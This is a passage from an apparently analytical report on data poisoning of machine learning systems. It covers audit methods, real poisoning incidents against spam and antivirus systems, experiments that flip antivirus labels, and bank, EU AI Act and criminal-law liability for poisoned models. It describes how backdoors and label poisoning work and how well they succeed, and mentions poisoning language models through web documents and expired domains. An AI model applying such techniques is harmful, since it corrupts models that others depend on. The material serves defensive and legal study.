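The result depends heavily on how the auditor measures similarity. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied a backdoor planted in image data by flipping 3% of the labels. When they measured similarity with a model trained on the poisoned labels, the audit's AUC was only 0.546, little better than guessing, because the model had learned to group the mislabelled images with their false class. With a public model not trained on those labels, the same audit reached 0.967.

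A good ranking didn't guarantee a safe model, though. On one pair of classes, the audit with the better AUC left 2.6 times as much of the backdoor's success after retraining as its rival did. Audits also delete good data. The backdoor's inventors recommended a defence that deleted 20% of every class, while Dey and Islam's preferred audit deleted 6% and protected the model better in that comparison. On three harder pairs, about a quarter of the attack's success remained even after that audit.

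The audit would also fail on fraud that imitates a customer's habits, because the nearest neighbours of such a payment are legitimate. It would flag the payment if the label were correct and pass it if somebody had flipped the label to "legitimate". A bank would do better to check suspicious labels against independent evidence, such as customers' complaints and investigators' files, and to record who changed each label and when.

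A trusted test set protects the evaluation rather than the training data. It contains cases whose labels the bank has checked carefully, and it is stored where the people who edit training labels can't alter it. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, recommends requiring every new classifier to handle such a set correctly before launch. He also recommends running the new and old classifiers on the same traffic to see how much their results differ.

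The test set needs many frauds. A random sample of 10,000 payments might contain only 20 frauds, so two extra misses would lower recall by ten percentage points, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 known frauds, a fall in recall from 88% to 47% would be unmistakable. But the test set won't reveal a backdoor unless it includes the trigger.

### Attacks on spam filters and antivirus software

Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, also gives one of the few first-hand accounts of poisoning outside a laboratory. Gmail's users can report that a message in their spam folder isn't spam, and the filter learns from these reports. Advanced groups of spammers regularly submitted huge numbers of false reports. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of these attempts got more spam through. He advises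 limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply.

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began identifying three harmless programs, including a Brother printer installer, as malware. Jia and Batchelder report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that somebody had poisoned Microsoft's automated systems with hundreds of crafted files the day before. The false alarms affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. In their slides, Batchelder and Jia (2013) add that attackers had used the anonymity network Tor to submit files and false usage data. The systems automatically produced rules for recognising malware, so this was poisoning in a broad sense, whether or not the systems used a trained model.

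The evidence of harm is weaker for VirusTotal, a service where anyone can upload a file to be checked by dozens of antivirus engines. McAfee researchers investigated a surge in samples of one ransomware family and found that someone had used a tool to generate many variants of a single file. All had the same compile time, and according to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, some wouldn't run. An earlier record of the case, *added VirusTotal case-study*, states that several antivirus vendors still labelled the variants as that ransomware, and that this poisoned the data used to train detectors. Neither record identifies a detector that got worse or establishes why someone uploaded the files.

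Newer experiments suggest how much damage such uploads could do. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made tiny changes to files that reversed the verdicts of antivirus engines but left the files looking almost the same to machine learning detectors. They used 13 engines to label the altered files, then added the files to the training data of eight detectors. They aimed to make the detectors misjudge the original files, 30 malicious and 30 harmless.

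With 100 poison samples for each file, the detectors misjudged 92.08% of the files on average. Their F1 scores on clean test data fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, and the attack still succeeded 82% of the time against the best of six defences. Yang and colleagues emphasise that each file required poisoning only 0.06% of records, but the total for all 60 files was 3.7%. With five samples per file, or 0.22% of records in total, the attack succeeded 56% of the time.

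They also uploaded altered files to VirusTotal itself. On average, 25.9 engines flagged the altered harmless files, up from none, and dataset builders commonly treat a file as malicious once about ten engines flag it. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues had already described a similar way to discredit harmless Android apps. Hiding malware was harder. The changes reduced the average number of engines that flagged it from 52.4 to 29.4, still far too many for a dataset builder to label it harmless, so this part of the attack succeeded only with the 13 engines in the laboratory.

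### No confirmed case at a bank

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a poisoned bank fraud model. The data-poisoning attacks in Zeng and colleagues' survey are experiments, and the best-documented real incidents concern spam and malware. One likely reason is that anyone can report an email or upload a file, while a bank's fraud labels come mostly from its own investigators and customers. A thief who controls a customer's phone could still supply a false label by answering the bank's text message asking whether a payment was genuine.

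Banks also have little reason to publicise such an attack, and they might not recognise one, because a fraud wrongly labelled legitimate looks like any other payment in their records. False alarms, by contrast, bring immediate complaints, as Microsoft found.

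## Legal exposure for fraud that a poisoned model missed

Suppose a thief poisons a bank's fraud detector, which then lets through a fraudulent €10,000 transfer from the account of a customer, Marek. No bank has publicly confirmed such an attack, so lawyers would have to apply rules written for ordinary fraud. Under payment law, whether Marek or the bank bears the loss depends mainly on who made the transfer. Separate rules require the bank to watch for crime, and a regulator can punish it for breaking them even if Marek gets all his money back.

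### When the thief makes the transfer

Marek typed his login details into a copy of the bank's website, and the thief used them to send the money. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the law now in force, this is an unauthorised payment. The bank must refund it by the end of the next business day after it learns of the fraud. Marek may have to cover up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if the bank proves he acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

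In October 2026 the EU's highest court ruled on the case of a Polish customer who had lost about €700 in this way and whose bank had refused to pay. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) explains that a bank must refund the customer first and can then try to recover the money if the customer was grossly negligent. The bank can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities.

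Unless Marek was at fault, the bank owes him at least €9,950, whether its detector was excellent, poisoned or switched off. Poisoning could make the bank liable for the remaining €50 too, because the customer pays nothing if the bank's own employee, or a company doing its work, caused the loss. A clerk who flipped labels might count as having caused it.

PSD2 excuses a bank from liability in abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances that it could not have avoided. But a bank would struggle to argue that a poisoning attack was unforeseeable, because such attacks have been public knowledge for about 20 years.

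British law on unauthorised payments is similar, with a limit of £35 instead of €50. If Marek were American, Regulation E would limit his loss to $50 if he reported the theft within two business days of learning that somebody had his login details, and to $500 if he took longer. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. But if he doesn't report a theft within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it, he can lose everything the thief takes after that, provided the bank could have stopped it if he had reported in time. The simulated attack on the Italian bank's customers lasted eight weeks, which is too short for this to matter, but a longer attack could shift some of the loss to customers who never read their statements.

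### When the customer is tricked into paying

Now suppose a caller posing as the bank's security team persuades Marek to send the €10,000 himself. This is authorised push payment fraud. PSD2 gives him no general right to a refund, because he made the payment, and Regulation E doesn't cover it either.

The UK treats such victims far more generously. Under rules that took effect in October 2024, a customer's bank must normally refund a domestic transfer within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. It can deduct up to £100, and it recovers half of the refund from the bank that received the money. On a loss of £10,000, Marek would get at least £9,900, and each bank would pay about £4,950. On a loss of £100,000, he would be at least £15,000 short. The banks can refuse if he was grossly negligent, unless he was a vulnerable customer. Showing that their fraud detectors worked properly is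 not grounds for refusal.

### What the new EU regulation would change

The EU has almost finished replacing PSD2's rules with a Payment Services Regulation. National governments adopted their position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). The main rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so not before late 2028.

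The compromise text that the Council of the EU circulated in April would give Marek a full refund if the caller posed as his bank and used a channel that appeared to belong to it, such as its phone number. He would have to notify the bank and the police promptly, and he would lose the right to a refund if he had been grossly negligent. A caller posing as a police officer or an investment adviser would not trigger this refund. The bank might recover some of its costs. A negotiator quoted in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal* said that online platforms where a fraud started will have to reimburse banks in certain cases.

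For unauthorised payments, the text gives customers less protection than the October ruling. A bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect the customer of gross negligence could withhold the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigated.

The detector also matters under two other provisions. Under Article 65, the bank must suspend a payment if its monitoring, or anything else it knows, gives it objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud. If it lets the payment through despite such reasons, the customer bears no loss unless he acted fraudulently. A poisoned detector that gives the transfer a low risk score removes one of the bank's reasons for suspicion, so the bank may owe less than if the detector had worked and staff had ignored the alarm. Marek would have to rely on other evidence, such as signs of malware on his phone, because an unusual payment isn't enough by itself.

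Article 83 requires both the sending and the receiving bank to monitor each payment. If Marek's bank can't show him that both did so, it must refund him. PwC Legal (2026) describes this as strict liability for monitoring failures, but the article applies most clearly when no monitoring took place. A bank with a poisoned detector could use its logs to show that it had scored the payment. Marek could reply that a detector trained to ignore a kind of fraud isn't a mechanism to "prevent and detect" it. His argument is reasonable, but a court would have to decide whether banks must succeed in detecting fraud or only try to.

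The same article requires banks to base their monitoring on previous payments, so they couldn't avoid poisoning by ignoring payment history. But it doesn't require them to treat every payment without a complaint as legitimate when they retrain their models.

### The test for American businesses

If Marek's account belonged to an American company, Regulation E would not apply. Most states use Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law. Under Article 4A, the company bears the loss from a transfer it didn't authorise if the bank followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on. The bank bears the loss instead if the company proves that the thief didn't get in through the company's employees or anything else under its control.

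In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves took about $589,000 from a construction company, and the bank recovered only part of it. The bank's software had given the transfers unusually high risk scores, but nobody at the bank acted on them. A federal appeals court held that the bank's security was not commercially reasonable. If a poisoned detector had scored the transfers, the scores might have been low, and the company would have had to challenge how the bank trained and tested its software.

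Courts compare a bank's procedure with those of similar banks, so a bank that retrained its detector in the usual way would have a good chance of winning. Courts might not consider the detector at all, because checks that a bank runs on its own initiative are not part of the agreed procedure.

The table shows what Marek would lose out of 10,000 euros, pounds or dollars, assuming that he wasn't grossly negligent:

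| Rules | Thief made the transfer | Customer was tricked into making it | Role of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, now | Up to €50 | €10,000 | Almost none |
| EU, new regulation | Up to €50 | Nothing if the caller posed as his bank; otherwise €10,000, unless the bank failed to monitor or ignored grounds for suspicion | Can decide who pays |
| UK | Up to £35 | Up to £100 | None |
| US consumer | Up to $50, or $500 if he is slow to report it | $10,000 | None |
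| US business | $10,000 if the bank followed a reasonable agreed procedure; otherwise usually nothing | $10,000 | Can decide who pays |

### The duty to look for crime

Regulators can still penalise the bank after it refunds Marek. American banks must run an anti-money-laundering programme and report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, normally within 30 days of detecting them. The reporting duty includes transactions that a bank had reason to suspect but didn't, so the model's failure to flag a transaction isn't a complete defence. Victims can't sue under this law, but the penalties can be far larger than the amounts stolen.

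In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US criminal charges and agreed to pay about $3.1 billion. It had not automatically monitored 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. TD had chosen not to monitor whole categories of payment and had held down spending on compliance, and the case did not involve poisoning. A bank that paid for good monitoring and was deceived would therefore have a much better defence.

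A proposed change would strengthen that defence. In April, FinCEN (2026), the US Treasury bureau responsible for these rules, proposed that once a bank has properly established its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. The programme would keep its four existing parts, which the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) lists as internal controls, independent testing, a compliance officer based in the United States, and staff training. The firm reports that FinCEN says enforcement against banks would focus on failures to carry out a programme rather than on criticism of its design.

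A bank's programme might require staff to check a random sample of unflagged payments every month. If they did so and still missed the poisoning, a regulator would struggle to call that a most serious failure, but a year of skipped checks would be harder to excuse.

According to K2 Integrity (2026), the proposal would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues a final rule, and three other agencies have proposed matching changes. The accounting firm BDO (2026) still listed the rule as a proposal in a summer tracker.

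EU banks must also monitor customers' transactions and report suspicions, under national laws based on a 2015 directive. Those laws must allow maximum fines for banks of at least €5 million or 10% of annual turnover. A single EU regulation will replace much of this national law in July 2027, and a new authority in Frankfurt will begin directly supervising about 40 of the riskiest institutions in 2028.

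### What American supervisors expect of a model

*Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other agencies on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve letter under which American banks had managed their models for 15 years. It also replaced a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical and machine learning models, such as a random forest that scores payments. It excludes simple fixed rules, AI agents and generative AI, including a language model that reviews the random forest's alarms.

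The guidance recommends that a bank validate a model before using it, with critical review by experts who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get changes made. The bank should then keep monitoring the model and compare its outputs with what happened. If the bank has labeled missed frauds as legitimate, this comparison would make a poisoned detector look accurate.

A bank that buys its fraud detector should also validate it, even if the supplier won't disclose the code or training data. The guidance recommends that a bank understand the data used to train a model it buys, but without access to that data, the bank may only be able to test the model on fraud cases the bank itself has confirmed.

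The guidance is not binding. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A company suing its bank under Article 4A could cite the guidance as evidence of what careful banks do.

### Incidents and suppliers under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is binding. It requires banks to protect and test their computer systems, detect unusual activity, report major incidents and control the risks from technology suppliers. (The next section covers how the EU AI Act treats fraud detectors.)

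DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. Secret changes to training labels by an employee would fit this definition. It is harder to apply when a thief only sends disguised transfers from customers' accounts, because the bank itself then mislabels those transfers as legitimate.

If the bank classifies an incident as major, it must send a first report within four hours of that decision and within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. An intermediate report follows within 72 hours, and a final one within a month. Losses above €100,000 count towards classifying an incident as major but aren't enough alone. The simulated thefts from thirty customers sometimes exceeded that sum, though a bank might not connect thirty separate complaints with its fraud detector for months.

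A bank that outsources fraud detection remains fully responsible for complying with DORA. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) lists terms the bank must put into the supplier's contract, including incident notification, audit and inspection rights, and cooperation with regulators. If the service supports a critical function, the supplier must take part in penetration tests modelled on real attackers. Such a test could include an attempt to poison the training data.

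Regulators can also supervise some suppliers directly. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first list of these suppliers in November 2025. On 2 December 2026, regulators signalled that the list could eventually include specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026).

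One poisoned update could affect many banks at once. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulated 60 AI suppliers and 220 banks. Compromising a supplier in the most critical group caused average losses about 8.3 times as large as compromising one in the middle group, although the top group scored only about 3.1 times as high for criticality. The data were synthetic, and the simulation treated a poisoned update like an ordinary outage, so it supports the concern about shared suppliers but can't show how much harm poisoning would do. Leytes also works for a company that sells fraud-detection software.

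### When being attacked is a defence

The bank's best argument is that it followed good practice and was itself a victim. This carries weight under laws that require the bank to behave reasonably, such as American anti-money-laundering law and Article 4A. To support it, the bank would need records from before the attack showing who could change labels, how it tested each retrained version and what it did when losses rose. It would also help if the thief had only sent payments that looked normal. If a bank employee had instead flipped thousands of labels unnoticed, the bank would have to explain its access controls.

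The argument is irrelevant to Marek's claim for an unauthorised payment and to a tricked customer's claim under the British rules, because the bank must pay whether or not it was careless. The practical justification is that the bank can improve the detector and spread the losses across all its customers, while Marek can do neither.

The bank can try to recover the money from the thief or from whoever supplied the detector. The new EU regulation would make technology suppliers liable to banks for failing to support customer authentication, up to the amount of the payment, but that provision doesn't cover fraud detection. A bank that bought a poisoned detector would have to rely on its contract with the supplier, and a cap on damages could leave it with most of the loss.

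## Duties on developers and crimes by attackers

Most of the laws covered so far depend on the harm caused, such as a leaked message, a fake review or a stolen payment. The EU's AI Act instead names data poisoning explicitly and requires some developers to guard against it before anyone is harmed. Product liability law determines who compensates people injured by a poisoned product, and computer crime law determines whether the attacker has committed an offence.

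### What developers of high-risk systems must do

The AI Act's rules on poisoning apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Some are AI systems in products that already need an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The rest are systems for uses listed in an annex, including screening job applicants and scoring people's creditworthiness, so the invented lender's loan model would be high-risk. A shop's chatbot and product recommendations would not be. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms to the annex, but the final law left them out.

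The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires developers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. A lender that trains only on its own old loans might need to do little more than strictly control who can edit the file, but one that buys records from several brokers would struggle to justify not checking them.

Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose an attacker poisons a hiring model so that it rejects one group. The employer then hires nobody from that group, so later training data contains no successful employees from it, and the bias may remain after the poison samples are gone.

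Article 10 deals with data quality. The amended version on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers to keep track of where data came from and how it was labelled, look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and use data that is free of errors "to the best extent possible". Flipped labels are plainly errors, but clean-label poison may contain no errors, so a developer would have to notice its origin or its effect on the model. A check for bias should have exposed the 22 false loans that stopped the invented lender from approving anyone in group B.

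Nobody has settled how much protection is enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the security rules for general-purpose models. Technical standards should eventually supply the detail, and authorities will presume that developers who follow them comply. But the standards bodies missed two deadlines. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

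### Why fraud detectors are exempt

Credit scoring is on the list because a low score can keep someone from getting a loan, a home or a phone contract, and because scoring models can repeat past discrimination, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 58*, part of the law's explanatory preamble. The recital exempts systems that detect financial fraud but gives no reason. Legislators may have seen little need for more rules because payment law already requires banks to monitor payments and DORA requires them to secure their software. A fraud detector also usually affects one payment rather than a person's access to credit, though it can lead to a frozen account.

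According to Mondaq's *high risk ai in financial services*, a law firm's account of the Commission's guidelines, the exemption applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. A bank that used one model both to block payments and to set credit limits might therefore lose it. The bank in the simulated theft from thirty customers would keep the exemption, even though retraining on missed frauds creates a feedback loop much like those Article 15 is meant to limit.

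### Dates and fines after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their developers significantly change the design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining on new data counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a hiring tool launched in November 2027 could keep learning from poisoned records for years without having to comply with Article 15.

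The amendments also confirm that a high-risk system meeting the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity rules. It must still meet Article 10's rules on data.

Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the amendments extended this to larger companies with fewer than 750 employees. Such a company with a turnover of €100 million would face a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million.

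### The most capable general-purpose models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiment took

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations,

about one five-hundredth of the threshold.

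*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of models above the threshold to test them against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity. It doesn't mention poisoning. *Recital 115* (European Commission) includes data sets among the things a developer could secure, but it is mostly about leaks, theft and unauthorised access. An intruder who rewrites a developer's training files is clearly the kind of threat it describes. Someone who plants 250 documents on the open web never enters the developer's systems, so the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks fits that attack better than the cybersecurity duty does. The voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance also includes checking training data for signs of tampering.

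These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent infringements.

### Compensation for defective software

None of that money goes to people harmed by a poisoned model. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives some of them a claim against the manufacturer. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI used over the internet, as a product. Each country must write the directive into its own law by that date, so claimants may have to wait in countries that miss the deadline.

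The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning and any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves, so Marek couldn't use it to recover his €10,000. Ana couldn't use it for the leak of her bank details unless, for example, the leak caused diagnosed depression. The directive is much better suited to dangerous medical advice, which can cause injury or death.

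Suppose a poisoned medical assistant recommends a drug combination that injures a patient, Lena. She can't see the training data, but a court can order the developer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect or causal link that Lena shows is likely. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption. Breaking a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury creates a similar presumption, so a breach of Article 15 could help Lena once that article applies.

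If a security weakness made the product defective, the developer is liable for all the damage Lena suffered, even though the attacker contributed to it. The developer can then try to recover the money from the attacker. An attack doesn't prove a defect, but an assistant that recommends dangerous drug combinations is probably less safe than patients are entitled to expect, whatever the cause.

A developer usually escapes liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is most plausible for a backdoor with an unknown trigger. It is weak for a model that gives the same bad advice to everyone, because a few test questions would reveal the problem.

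The developer might also argue that advice is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that the mistake didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Lena could answer that the software itself malfunctioned, whereas the newspaper was only the medium for a columnist's error.

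### Official guidance and reasonable care

People with other kinds of loss may have to sue for negligence, which means proving that the company didn't take reasonable care. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have made some of these claims easier.

Official guidance can help establish what reasonable care is. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on AI data security. The agencies name maliciously modified data as one of three main risks, along with the data supply chain and gradual changes in the data. They recommend tracking where data came from, verifying it with hashes and digital signatures, and controlling who can change it. They also warn about expired domains, the weakness that Carlini and colleagues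 exposed.

The advice isn't binding, but a claimant could use it to show that the company should have known about the risk and that precautions were available. Some American courts weigh precautions with a formula from a 1947 case, under which a company is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If checking hashes costs $5,000 and would remove a 1% chance of a $2 million loss, it saves an expected $20,000, so skipping it looks careless.

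The company might be liable even if its competitors skip the check too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although most other tugs had none either.

The company could reply that "best practices" go beyond the legal minimum, and that the agencies wrote mainly for government, defence and critical infrastructure. If it had followed the advice, it could cite that in its defence. Many American courts also reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The advice may therefore matter more in contract disputes, or when a regulator decides whether security was appropriate under the GDPR.

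### Changing a company's dataset

Prosecutors would have to fit poisoning into offences written for hacking and sabotage:

| Law | What the attacker must have done | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, damage offence | Knowingly sent information, code or a command, and so intentionally caused damage without authorisation; damage includes impairing the integrity of data or a program | 10 years for a first offence if losses reach $5,000; usually one year for lesser harm |
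| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Knowingly done something unauthorised to a computer, meaning to impair a program or the reliability of data, or being reckless about it | 10 years |
| EU Directive 2013/40 | Intentionally and without right altered or damaged data, or seriously hindered a system, for example by inputting data | Set by each country, but at least two years, or five if the damage is serious |

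Someone who breaks into a company's systems and alters its training data would commit an offence under all three laws. An employee who is allowed to edit the data is a less clear case. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a number plate in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database.

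That ruling probably wouldn't protect a clerk who secretly flips fraud labels, because the damage offence depends on whether the damage, rather than the access, was authorised. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who had sabotaged his employer's systems, even though his job gave him full access to them. In Britain, too, a clerk's permission to correct labels is very unlikely to cover falsifying them.

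### Submitting false records through an ordinary account

Fake shoppers, poisoned chat transcripts and false Wikipedia edits arrive through channels open to the public, but a prosecutor could argue that public access doesn't authorize sabotage. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent his former employer about five million emails. The English High Court held that the owner of an email system consents to receive ordinary messages, but not messages sent to disrupt it. By the same reasoning, a shop that invites reviews doesn't consent to thousands meant to corrupt its recommender. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), an American appeals court held that a flood of calls and emails could count as damage.

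The defence would say that those floods stopped people using the systems, while a recommender that trains on fake visits keeps running as designed. Lying on a form also isn't hacking, and according to the preamble to the EU directive, breaching a website's terms shouldn't by itself make access a crime. The directive's offence of interfering with data covers altering data but not inputting it. Inputting data is covered only if it seriously hinders a system. A prosecutor could say that the false records altered the model's parameters, but the company's own training software made that change.

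The British offence fits best because it expressly covers the reliability of data. If the attacker was after money, ordinary fraud law is even simpler. The thief in the bank simulation commits fraud with every transfer, whether or not the detector learns from it.

### Publishing poison on one's own website

No court appears to have decided whether it is a crime to publish poison for crawlers to collect, as supporters of Poison Fountain do.

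The case for prosecution starts with intent, which is easy to prove because the campaign has stated its aim. It doesn't matter much that the developer fetched the poisoned data itself, since people who put malware on their own websites can be guilty even though the victims download it. American law also punishes attempts, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that any model had become worse.

But malware can take over a computer as soon as somebody opens it, while a misleading page affects a model only if a developer copies it, fails to filter it out and trains on it. Website owners have no general duty to provide good training data, and the US Constitution protects many false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. Under a broad reading of the damage offence, the reporter who published the hot-dog ranking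 to see whether chatbots would repeat it could also be guilty of a crime.

Artists have a stronger defence than Poison Fountain does. Researchers at the University of Chicago made two free tools that alter a picture in ways people barely notice. Glaze makes it harder for a model to imitate the artist's style. Nightshade teaches a model wrong associations, such as drawing a cat when someone asks for a dog. Its makers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that developers have a reason to pay for licences.

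An artist can argue that she changed only her own work and that nobody had to copy it. EU copyright law lets her reserve her rights against commercial data mining, and a developer that ignored the reservation would have weak grounds to complain about the work it copied. But Nightshade is designed to damage how a model depicts dogs in general, so it also harms users who never copied anything, which makes it harder to defend than Glaze. The artist's argument would fail completely if she sold a poisoned picture to a developer as clean training data.

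Buying an expired domain to poison an image dataset is harder to excuse. The attacker owns the website, as the artist does, but has no work to protect and exploits developers' reliance on a list that links the address to a different picture.
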